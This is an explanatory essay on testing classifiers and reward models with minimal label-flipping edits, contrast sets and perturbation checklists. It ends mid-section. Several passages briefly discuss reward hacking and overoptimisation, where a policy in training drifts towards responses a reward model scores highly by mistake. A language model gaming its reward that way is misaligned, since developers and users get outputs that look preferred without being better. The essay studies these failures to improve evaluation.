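# Why label-flipping minimal edits break down for open-ended generated responses

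## How label-flipping edits test a classifier, and what a reward model does instead

A label-flipping minimal edit is a small change to a text that changes its correct label. For example, replacing "dull" with "gripping" in a one-line film review turns a negative review into a positive one. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use such edits to test classifiers, checking whether the classifier's answer changes when the correct label does. The method suits tasks where every text has one right label from a short list. It is much less useful for testing reward models, which score a language model's free-form responses during its training.

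### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. In natural language inference, the classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The gold label is the answer that counts as correct for a test item, usually because people have agreed on it. Developers typically collect many labelled texts, split them at random, train on one part and report accuracy on the other.

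The random split has a weakness, because the writers' habits turn up in both parts. The standard example is SNLI, an inference dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw a description of a scene and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of a contradiction. So was "sleeping", since a sleeping person contradicts nearly any activity in the premise. Traces like these were enough to classify about two thirds of SNLI correctly. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained a network on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 69% of the test pairs correctly, where always choosing the most common label would have scored about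 35%. Inference needs both sentences, so the network reached this score without learning inference.

### Contrast sets

Collecting more data in the same way reproduces the same biases. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes keeping the existing test items and also testing models on slightly altered versions of each one.

Take a test item $x$ with gold label $y$. Let $d(x, x')$ measure how far apart two texts are, and let $\epsilon$ be some small distance. The local decision boundary around $x$ is the set of all nearby texts together with their gold labels:

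$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

Although the "boundary" is a set of labelled points, the labels show where the correct line between classes runs. The test compares that line with the classifier's own. A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from this neighbourhood, usually of points where $y' \neq y$. A classifier with predictions $\hat{y}$ has contrast consistency on the set if $\hat{y} = y'$ for every $(x', y')$ in $C(x)$. The published scores also count the original item as a member of the set.

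The definition relies on a distance $d$, but Gardner and colleagues gave no formula for it. They left both the distance and the choice of neighbours to expert judgement, preferably that of the people who built the dataset. They also advised editors not to look at a model's outputs while editing, to avoid biasing the test towards one model's quirks. An adversarial example is nearly the reverse of a contrast set, because the attacker tries to change the model's answer while keeping the gold label the same.

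One of their edited items is based on a negative film review from the IMDb collection. The critic acknowledges the ambition of a filmmaker called Park but marvels that all his effort should "add up to so very little". In the edited review, the effort has "come to fruition". The premise changes from "promising" to "perfect", the gags from "copious" to "hilarious", and a film that "fails miserably" to connect with its audience now "creates a deep connection". The opening words about ambition and vision are unchanged, as is the remark that offbeat humour abounds. The gold label changes from negative to positive. A classifier that relies on the unchanged words gives both versions the same label and gets one wrong.

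This edit isn't strictly minimal, because it changes several phrases and the review would probably have turned positive even without "hilarious gags". The extra changes do little harm when the label is sentiment, since they all make the review more positive.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand items took about a person-week, though sentences for grammatical parsing took fifteen minutes each. They then ran a model at or near the state of the art on each dataset. Selected results follow, in percent. The metric differs by task, so scores are easier to compare within a task than between tasks.

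| Dataset and task | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM: is a viewpoint for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP: counting and arithmetic over a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
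| UD English: which word does a phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The largest fall, on DROP, is almost 26 points. On IMDb, BERT got 6.2% of the original reviews wrong and 15.8% of the edited ones, which adds up to 22.0%, and it failed 22.2% of the pairs. If both error rates cover the same reviews, BERT rarely got both versions of a review wrong, so when it failed a pair, it nearly always gave both versions the same label, which is the behaviour the test is meant to catch.

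The result is starker for parsing, where a parser that scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark could almost never switch a phrase's attachment when an edit required it. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". If the phrase becomes "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Consistency is harder to achieve on larger sets, so the column needs some care when comparing datasets. A BoolQ set holds about five edited versions on average, against one for IMDb.

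To check whether the edited items were just harder or badly made, the researchers answered items that colleagues had written. On IMDb, they scored 94.3% on originals and 93.9% on edits. On Quoref, a reading task, they scored 95.2% on originals and 88.4% on edits, a much smaller drop than the model's 15 points.

Gardner and colleagues also write that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power", a limit that applies to everything built on their method. If a model fails on an edited item, its boundary departs from the correct one near that item. Passing is much weaker evidence that the boundary is correct, because nobody can label every nearby text and the model may still fail on an edit no one wrote.

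Later models have nearly solved some of these contrast sets but not others. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, reran the sets on Flan-T5, a model with 11 billion parameters. IMDb was close to solved, but consistency stayed low elsewhere, and having the model reason step by step did not raise consistency on any dataset. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) presents a newer contrast set of 416 items for detecting misogyny in mixed Hindi and English, with minimal pairs that distinguish using an abusive expression from mentioning or condemning it. A frontier language model labelled all 416 correctly. The paper counts this as independent validation of the labels, which is hard to accept because the same model had helped write the items.

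### Crowdsourced edits and tests without labels

Kaushik and colleagues had used much the same kind of edit, but they wanted training data as well as a test. They paid crowd workers to rewrite reviews so that the opposite label applied, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Workers inserted sarcasm, swapped adjectives, or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". The original and edited texts together are called counterfactually augmented data.

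Two workers edited each review, but the positions they changed overlapped by only about 25% on average, and by 16% in the longest reviews. So even with the same label and instruction, there was no single minimal edit for a review.

A linear model did poorly on whichever kind of review it had not been trained on. When trained on 1,700 original reviews, it scored 80.0% on originals and 51.0% on edited ones, which is about chance. When trained only on edited reviews, it scored 91.2% on edits and 58.3% on originals. Training on both sets together gave 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edits. Extra data alone does not explain the improvement, because doubling the number of original reviews left accuracy on edits at 54.3%. BERT's accuracy fell less when it was trained only on originals, from 87.4% on originals to 82.2% on edits.

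Flipping the gold label is only one use for an edit. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, calls tests of this kind sensitivity tests and sets them beside invariance tests, where the edit should make no difference to the correct answer. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put both ideas into a practical toolkit called CheckList, modelled on the way engineers test software. It has three types of test:

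- A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple labelled examples aimed at one skill. "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not come out negative. Commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed between 90% and 100% of sentences like it.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant and expects the same output. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline changed Google's answer in 20.8% of cases.
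- A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect has a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. Google's score rose by more than the permitted 0.1 in 34.6% of tests with added negative phrases.

Invariance and directional tests require the tester to know only how the output before an edit should relate to the output after it, so no text needs a gold label. A contrast set requires someone to determine the right answer for each edited item.

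### Why flipping the label weakens a shortcut

The underlying idea is that no single word should reveal the label by itself. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) formalize this in *Competency Problems*. Let $x_i = 1$ mean that word $i$ appears in a text, and let $y$ be a label that is either 0 or 1. In what they call a competency problem, $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every word. "Amazing" can appear in praise, in sarcasm or after "not", so a competent reader needs the rest of the sentence to decide.

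Real datasets depart from this, and the paper models the departure as selective rejection. Imagine someone assembling a dataset from a fair supply of texts. Whenever a text contains word $i$ and has label 0, they throw it back with probability $r_i$. Among texts with the word, every positive one survives and only a fraction $1 - r_i$ of the negative ones do. The share of positives therefore becomes

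$$p_b(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2 - r_i}$$

If the collector rejects half of the negative texts containing "amazing", two thirds of the remaining texts with that word are positive. Gathering more data the same way only makes the estimate of that proportion more precise.

Now let an editor take texts from this biased pile, change each one and label the result by hand. Two quantities matter. The edit sensitivity $s_i$ is the probability that the label changed, among edited texts that contain word $i$. The second, $e_i$, is the probability that the edit itself put the word there. Under strong independence assumptions, the edited data have

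$$p_e(y' \mid x'_i) = \frac{1 - r_i\left(s_i - e_i s_i + \frac{e_i}{2}\right)}{2 - r_i}$$

In this example, $r_i$ is still one half and the editor never changes "amazing", so $e_i = 0$. If no edit flips the label, the word still appears with a positive label two thirds of the time. If every edit flips it, that share falls to one third. If half of the edits flip it, the share is one half, and the word gives a classifier no information about the label.

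Setting the expression equal to one half and simplifying gives $r_i(1 - e_i)(1 - 2s_i) = 0$. This holds if the original data is unbiased ($r_i = 0$), if the word is newly inserted everywhere it appears ($e_i = 1$), or if edits flip the label half the time ($s_i = 1/2$). Unbiased data would need no correction, and the second option makes no sense for language, so the practical advice is to flip the label in about half of the edits.

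The same arithmetic explains why original and edited reviews work well as a pair. A word that the editor leaves unchanged appears once under each label. The linear models of Kaushik and colleagues had associated "horror", among other words, with negative reviews. If both reviews in a pair contain "horror", a classifier that relies on that word alone gets exactly one right.

Gardner and colleagues call their independence assumptions unrealistic for human edits and offer the result as a guideline. Existing data partly supported it. In edited BoolQ questions, the median sensitivity was 0.429, close to the recommended half, and almost every word's association with the label was within the range expected by chance. In IMDb, every edit flipped the label, and the edited reviews alone had about as many words associated with the label as the originals.

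Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, also objected to the theory's premise, disputing that all correlations between single features and labels have the same status. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) goes further, arguing that the label does depend on some of the features researchers call spurious, so a model should not ignore them. Negation is an obvious candidate, since the word "not" can create a contradiction even though its presence alone is not a reliable sign of one.

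Label-flipping edits have had mixed results as training data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared training on 8,300 original and edited SNLI examples with training on 8,300 ordinary ones. The set with edits gave no advantage on text from other sources, and it led to worse results on test sentences with an irrelevant negation added.

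*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found a likely reason. Editors tend to make only a few kinds of change, and a model trained on those changes can neglect other features that matter just as much. A model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79% on new insertions but 55% on edits involving negation, where a model trained on ordinary data scored 69%. Huang and colleagues still recommended the edits as a test, and these results don't discredit that use, but they show that the edits' usefulness depends heavily on which ones people think of.

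### From labels to scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how much a person would like the response. Developers need this score when no rule can check an answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses two such tasks. In one, a language model reads a conversation between a counsellor and a patient and writes the counsellor's next reply. The reward model for this task learned from clinical psychologists' annotations, and a higher score means a psychologist is more likely to prefer the reply. The other task is writing stories. Neither task has a list of labels to choose from, and two excellent answers may share very few words.

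*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, made the standard method widely known. The developers first trained a language model on example answers written by people. They then asked labellers to rank four to nine responses to the same prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. They used these pairs to train a reward model $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $x$ is now the prompt, $y$ the response and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters.

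The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training minimises $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$, averaged over the pairs. Suppose the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

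A reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1. The training data don't define what a score of 2 means by itself. The InstructGPT developers had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the objective only requires the reward model to rank pairs correctly. It adds that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, because two reasonable annotators may disagree and a labeller may reward a confident but wrong answer.

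This recipe is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model that adds one linear layer to a 72-billion-parameter language model to produce the score, and trains on human preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry objective. The usual design, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), reads the score at the last token of the response and discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. A single number therefore combines all the response's strengths and weaknesses. Some newer reward models are generative, which means they write out a judgement. *RRC* (2026), which compares the two designs, trains its generative versions on people's written feedback as well as their choices.

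Once the reward model exists, developers use it to train a policy, which is the language model that writes the responses. The policy receives a prompt and produces a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In simplified form, the InstructGPT developers maximised the average of

$$r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

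where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from and $\beta$ sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from that starting point. They added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which means raising the reward model's score past the point where actual quality stops improving.

### Five things the test takes for granted

Film reviews are well suited to label-flipping tests. These tests rely on five conditions, all of which are harder to meet with a reward model.

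- There is a boundary to cross. Two labels divide all reviews into two groups, and an edit can carry a review from one to the other. A reward model gives each response a number, and whether an edit changes which of two responses scores higher depends on the other response.
- Someone knows the correct label after the edit. People labelled the edited IMDb reviews about as accurately as the originals. InstructGPT's labellers, choosing between responses, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.
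- The edit changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. In a sentiment test a sloppy edit is forgivable as long as the sentiment ends up where the editor wanted it. A score for overall quality may respond to anything in the text, including changes that the editor never meant to make.
- The test items sample the inputs that matter. Contrast sets borrow their starting points from an existing test set, on the understanding that it resembles the texts the classifier is for. A request for a story or for advice has no comparable stock of typical answers, and the answers shift as the policy learns.
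- Nobody chooses the inputs to exploit the model. Film critics write for readers, and the classifier's mistakes have no influence on what they write next. A policy in training moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, and that includes the responses it scores highly by mistake.

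## A score has no boundary for an edit to cross

A sentiment classifier also computes a number, usually the probability that a review is positive, and its answer changes when that probability crosses one half. This threshold is meaningful because the classifier was trained on individually labeled reviews. Bradley-Terry training only compares responses to the same prompt, so its data contain no boundary between good and bad responses.

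### Scores are fixed only within a prompt

Take a reward model $r(x, y)$ and build a second one by adding an amount $C(x)$, which can differ between prompts but is the same for every response to one prompt:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)$$

The addition cancels in the difference that the Bradley-Terry formula uses:

$$r'(x, y_w) - r'(x, y_l) = r(x, y_w) + C(x) - r(x, y_l) - C(x) = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

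For any pair, both models give the same probability, so ordinary preference data cannot favour one over the other. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined for this reason.

Suppose $C(x)$ is 3 for a request for a poem and −5 for a question about tax. A poor poem might then score 2 and an excellent tax answer −1. A cut-off at zero would accept the poem and reject the tax answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a dataset of rated responses, also warns that a response that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 2 on another. The InstructGPT developers' shift of the zero point doesn't help, because it moves every prompt's scores by the same amount.

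Training a policy doesn't expose the problem either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $C(x)$. Under the penalised objective used for InstructGPT, that policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(r(x, y)/\beta)$. Adding $C(x)$ to the reward multiplies this expression by the same factor for every response to the prompt, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

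Developers therefore have little reason to fix the constant. Eisenstein and colleagues had one because they wanted to combine several reward models, for example by taking the median score, which is meaningless if each model has its own constants. They added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. A score of zero then lies somewhere near the middle of the training responses to a prompt, even if all of those responses are bad.

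Comparing responses to different prompts would remove part of the freedom, because the constants for different prompts would have to agree. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that nothing in the theory forbids such comparisons. But adding the same number to every score would still change no preference, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, so someone would still have to choose the threshold.

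### One edit against two rivals

If an editor deletes a correct and useful explanation from a response, its score should fall, for example from 2.0 to 1.5. To get a yes-or-no result, the tester needs a second response to compare with the first.

| Rival's score | Lead before edit | Probability before | Lead after edit | Probability after | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.3 | 0.57 | survives |
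| 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.57 | −0.2 | 0.45 | flips |

The reward model's score fell by half a point in both rows, but a tester who counts flips would record a failure against the first rival and a pass against the second. The preference flips only if the rival scores between 1.5 and 2.0. Against a very weak rival at −3, the probability would fall only from 0.993 to 0.989.

Losing half a point multiplies the odds of the response being preferred by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, whatever the rival's score. Contrast sets for film reviews don't have this difficulty, because an edited review is positive or negative regardless of any other review.

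### Adding a zero point

Developers can give the score a boundary by adding information that ordinary pairs lack. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, define a good response as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference response. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. No canned reply could serve as the reference for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and estimated the score that 85% of responses fall below. This gives every prompt a threshold, but the threshold still depends on how other responses score. Choosing a different percentile or sampling from a stronger policy would move it, and some edits would no longer cross it.

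Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, change what the labellers do. Besides choosing a response, a labeller can reject all of them. The score becomes

$$R(x, y) = \log \frac{P(\text{choose } y)}{P(\text{reject all})}$$

and a response counts as acceptable when $R(x, y) > 0$. The standard can vary with the prompt, so that a factual question has a stricter one than a creative request.

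Label-flipping edits make sense again under this scheme, since an edit can turn an acceptable response into an unacceptable one. But they would test the reward model only near the boundary at zero. Once a policy writes mostly acceptable responses, its training depends on differences between scores above zero, and an edit that lowers a response's score from 2.0 to 1.5 doesn't flip its label.

Another option is to train on ratings of single responses. Annotators for HelpSteer2 rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the reward models learned to predict the ratings. Scores from these models can be compared across prompts. A tester could set a helpfulness cut-off at 3, but the scale gives no particular reason to choose 3 over 2.

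### Treating a pair as a two-class problem

Most reward models have none of this. The main attempt to apply flipping edits to them anyway takes the rival response as given. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start with two responses that a reward model has already scored. They call the higher-scoring one chosen ($y_+$) and the other rejected ($y_-$). Because there are only two possible outcomes, they treat the comparison as binary classification. They then edit one response and compare it with the other, unedited response.

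- The edit is a counterfactual if the preference flips. An edited chosen response $y'_+$ must fall below the rejected one, so that $r(x, y'_+) < r(x, y_-)$, or an edited rejected response $y'_-$ must rise above the chosen one, so that $r(x, y'_-) > r(x, y_+)$.
- The edit is a semifactual if the preference stays as it was.

In their illustration, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The chosen response recommends revising bonding types and practising with a friend, while the rejected one vaguely suggests reading a book. Replacing "bonding types" with "some things" makes the chosen response less helpful and lowers its score, but it still scores higher than the rejected one, so the edit is a semifactual. Changing the chosen response to tell the student to copy from the friend flips the preference.

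The edits cover 15 attributes: avoiding an answer, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity and verbosity. Some come from earlier work and others from GPT-4o, the language model that also writes the edits. For each attribute, GPT-4o first picks out the relevant words in a response, then rewrites the response around them, making a chosen response worse on that attribute or a rejected one better. GPT-4o is also instructed to make the edited chosen response worse than the rejected one, or the edited rejected response better than the chosen one. Each pair yields 30 edited responses, one per attribute for each original. The reward model scores them only after they are written, so a flip isn't guaranteed.

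For each attribute, Jiang and colleagues then compute a preference flip rate, the share of pairs in which the edit for that attribute flips the preference. They calculate it separately for edits to chosen and rejected responses. They tested three small open reward models, with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. On a dataset about harmlessness, one model stood out for flipping most often when edits to the chosen response concerned harmlessness, avoiding an answer, sensitivity or neutrality. It was the only one of the three trained on that dataset, which is some evidence that flip rates reflect real differences between models.

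The method depends on finding flips. Jiang and colleagues took 150 pairs from each of three datasets and counted how often at least one of the 15 edits to a response produced a flip. For comparison, they had GPT-4o make 15 random rewrites of each response, without specifying an attribute or direction.

| Dataset | Edits | Flip found for chosen | Flip found for rejected | Flip found for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
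| Harmlessness dialogues | by attribute | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| | random | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Helpfulness dialogues | by attribute | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| | random | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| HelpSteer2 | by attribute | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| | random | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Aiming the edits clearly helps, but for two thirds of the HelpSteer2 pairs, 15 attempts on each side did not produce a flip in both directions.

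### Why flips were rarer on HelpSteer2

Responses in the two dialogue datasets are usually one or a few sentences long. HelpSteer2 responses are much longer, so small edits may get lost in them. Jiang and colleagues put their length at about 800 words, but the HelpSteer2 paper reports an average of 1,493 characters, or about 250 words.

The results for chosen responses don't fit this reading. Editing these responses flipped the preference in 83% of HelpSteer2 pairs, slightly more than in either dialogue dataset. Nearly all of the drop comes from rejected responses.

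Length hasn't prevented flips in classification either. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) changed a sentiment classifier's answer on every one of 5,000 IMDb reviews, altering about 17% of the words on average. The reviews averaged around 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), not much shorter than HelpSteer2 responses. Their method had a big advantage because it used the classifier's gradients to choose which words to replace and kept searching until the answer changed.

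The HelpSteer2 edits were also smaller, averaging 0.31 on a word-level measure of change, against 0.65 and 0.61 for the dialogue datasets. The change in meaning was even smaller by comparison. Length may partly explain this, since rewriting around a few words leaves most of a long response unchanged. But when Jiang and colleagues dropped the instruction to stay near the selected words, the average edit grew to 0.50 and the share of pairs with flips on both sides rose only from 0.33 to 0.39, an increase well within the variation between their samples.

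The choice of pairs may matter more. Jiang and colleagues kept only HelpSteer2 pairs in which annotators had rated one response higher on all five attributes. Those attributes include complexity and verbosity, so the better response was also the more detailed one. If a reward model agrees with the annotators, the rejected response is worse in several ways, and editing one attribute is unlikely to reverse the preference. Spoiling a good response is easier because one serious fault can be enough. This asymmetry, combined with the wide margin between the responses, would explain why chosen responses flipped so often and rejected ones so rarely.

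The evidence for this is incomplete. In some pairs the reward model preferred the response that annotators rated lower, so the edits were improving a response the model already scored higher. Flips on both sides should have been much easier to find there, but the share was 0.38, against 0.29 where model and annotators agreed, and both figures varied a lot between samples. Annotators' margins are also only a proxy for the gap between the reward model's own scores, which is the gap an edit has to overcome. The three datasets differ in length, edit size and choice of pairs, so the drop to 0.33 can't be attributed to any one of these.

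### Explaining a prediction and testing it

A flip on its own doesn't show whether the reward model was right. The method of Ross and colleagues accepts an edit as soon as the model's prediction changes to the target answer, whether or not that answer is correct for the edited text. Such an edit helps explain the model because it identifies something the prediction depends on. A contrast set tests the model, because people decide the correct answer for each edited item without consulting the model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, concludes that contrast sets can't be used to explain a model because no model is involved in making them.

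Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, illustrates the difference with a bank's automated system that rejects a loan applicant. The system would have approved her if she earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan, which is a useful explanation. It would also have approved her if she had falsely claimed to own two more pets, which is a way of fooling it. The same search for a small change that alters the output can find either edit, and telling them apart requires a view on who should get a loan.

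If the model's original answer was correct and there are two possible answers, an edit has four possible outcomes:

| | Prediction changes | Prediction stays |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer changes | correct | error: the model missed a relevant change |
| Correct answer stays | error: the model reacted to an irrelevant change | correct |

Calling an edit a counterfactual or a semifactual shows whether the model's preference changed, but not whether the correct answer did. For a pair of responses, the correct answer is whichever response is better. Jiang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make edits that would reverse this, but did not collect judgements on whether the edits had done so. They suggest that people or a language model could label the new pairs later. Those labels would also depend on the other response, because a response made worse by an edit may still be better than a bad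 alternative. People may also disagree about which response is better.

In one of their examples, a user asks about betting on dog fights, and the reward model prefers a response that avoids the question. Several edits made the rejected response argue against such betting, and its score rose, as it should. The score also rose when edits added detail on how to spot a winning dog, and one of these edited responses outscored the chosen one. Counting flips doesn't distinguish this harmful change of preference from the sensible ones.

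### What is lost in counting flips

One practical advantage of counting flips is that it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten doesn't add or remove any flips, so a tester can compare models that use very different ranges.

Counting preference flips hides how much an edit changes the score. An edit that lowers a response's score by 0.01 can flip the preference in a close pair, while one that lowers it by 3 can leave the preference unchanged if the two scores were far apart. This also affects comparisons between models. When edits improved rejected HelpSteer2 responses, the largest of the three reward models flipped its preference more often than the others on every attribute. Jiang and colleagues describe it as more sensitive, but a narrower gap between its scores for the original pairs would produce the same pattern.

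Checking only whether the preference flips can also hide the direction of an edit's effect. If an edit is supposed to make the chosen response worse but the reward model raises its score, the preference stays the same and the edit counts as a semifactual, just like an edit that correctly lowered the score a little. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and found an example. GPT-4o had made some evasive replies less appropriate by inserting "the hell" into questions such as "What do you mean?" In the dog-fighting example, this raised the score of the chosen response. That response was already ahead, so the higher score could not flip the preference and reveal the mistake.

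A follow-up test compared each edited reply with its own original instead of with a rival reply. Across 110 such pairs, the three small reward models scored the rude version higher in 51% to 75% of cases. Two stronger models with 8 billion parameters did so in 30% and 15%. Both versions answer the same prompt, so the unknown constant cancels out of the comparison.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses changes in score instead of flips. It trains a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's preference, such as "breaks the process into ordered steps". An editing model then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A reason passes if the first response's score rises and the second's falls. With one version of the trained explainer, 41% to 48% of reasons passed, depending on the reward model, compared with 19%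 to 23% of reasons based on the fixed attributes of Jiang and colleagues. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because its training rewarded success on this same check. The check also ignores the size of the change, so a rise of 0.01 counts as much as a rise of 2.

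## There is often no single correct judgement to flip

Even when an edited response is compared with its original instead of a rival response, the tester still has to know which version is better. Nobody disputes the new label when an editor changes "dull" to "gripping" in a film review. But if the edit turns a paragraph of advice into a bulleted list, the right judgement depends on the advice, the question and the reader, and sometimes there is no right judgement.

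### Four reasons a gold label can be missing

- Several responses are equally good. If someone asks for a metaphor about time, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver" both answer the request. Replacing one with the other changes the whole text, and the correct judgement is still a tie.
- Quality has several criteria, and an edit can improve one at the expense of another. Adding three exceptions to an explanation of a tax rule makes it more accurate and harder to follow.
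- People differ. After a paragraph becomes a list, one reader finds the points faster and another misses the reasoning that connected them. Neither has made a mistake.
- The prompt leaves the standard open. A request to explain Schrödinger's cat may come from a child or a physics student, and simplifying the answer helps one and shortchanges the other.

These cases need different repairs. If two versions are equally good, a tester can require their scores to stay close, as in an invariance test. If criteria conflict, the tester can ask for a separate judgement on each one. If people differ, the correct answer is a proportion, such as 60% for the list and 40% for the paragraph. If the prompt is open, the tester can often fix it by adding a sentence about who is asking. A split vote looks much the same in all four cases, so the tester can't tell from the votes alone which repair to make.

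### From a flipped label to an expected change

Developers of automatic metrics ran into this problem before reward models were common. Metrics such as BLEU score machine-written text, usually by comparing it with human-written text. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) tested 25 metrics on six tasks, including translation, summarisation, dialogue and image captioning. People judge the outputs of these tasks on 18 criteria, including fluency, coverage of the source and whether a chatbot is interesting to talk to.

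They first checked whether the criteria correlate in existing human ratings. For most pairs, the correlation was moderate (0.3 to 0.5) or low (below 0.3). The highest, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a chatbot was. Translation is an exception, since earlier work had found a correlation of 0.69 between fluency and faithfulness to the source, which makes a single translation score easier to defend. For the other tasks, a single score has to weigh criteria against one another, and the ratings don't determine how much each criterion should count.

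The researchers then adapted CheckList, the testing toolkit of Ribeiro and colleagues. They wrote 34 templates, most of which damage one criterion. For example, one drops phrases from a description to reduce its coverage. Instead of asking whether a label flips, they asked how far the score should fall. Let $h$ be the human score, $f$ the metric's score (both scaled from 0 to 1), $p$ the original text and $\hat{p}$ the edited one. The deviation is

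$$s = \big(h(\hat{p}) - h(p)\big) - \big(f(\hat{p}) - f(p)\big)$$

If people would lower a text's score by 0.7 after an edit and the metric lowers it by 0.1, then $s = -0.7 + 0.1 = -0.6$. A negative value means the metric reacted too little. The test needs no boundary or rival text, and it can represent an edit that makes a response only slightly worse.

The human side of the formula is fairly crude. Fifteen computer science graduates rated, from 0 to 10, how much each kind of edit would change a sentence's meaning or essence, and Sai and colleagues averaged the ratings to get a penalty for each kind. Changing a number therefore gets the same penalty whether a birth year moves by one year or by forty. The graduates also gave a high penalty to replacing a chatbot's reply with "I'm sorry, can you repeat?", because a chatbot that often says this is undesirable. But a single request to repeat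 something may be reasonable, even if making it often is not.

Even so, the test revealed failures that correlations with human ratings had not shown. BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore were among the metrics that correlated best with human ratings overall, but their scores for translations fell far too little when an edit added a negation or changed a name or number.

A reward model's scores have no fixed range, but inverting the Bradley-Terry formula converts the share of people who prefer one response to another into an expected score difference. If 60% of people prefer the original to the edited version, the original should score higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If 90% prefer it, the difference should be about 2.2.

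### Five attributes put to a vote

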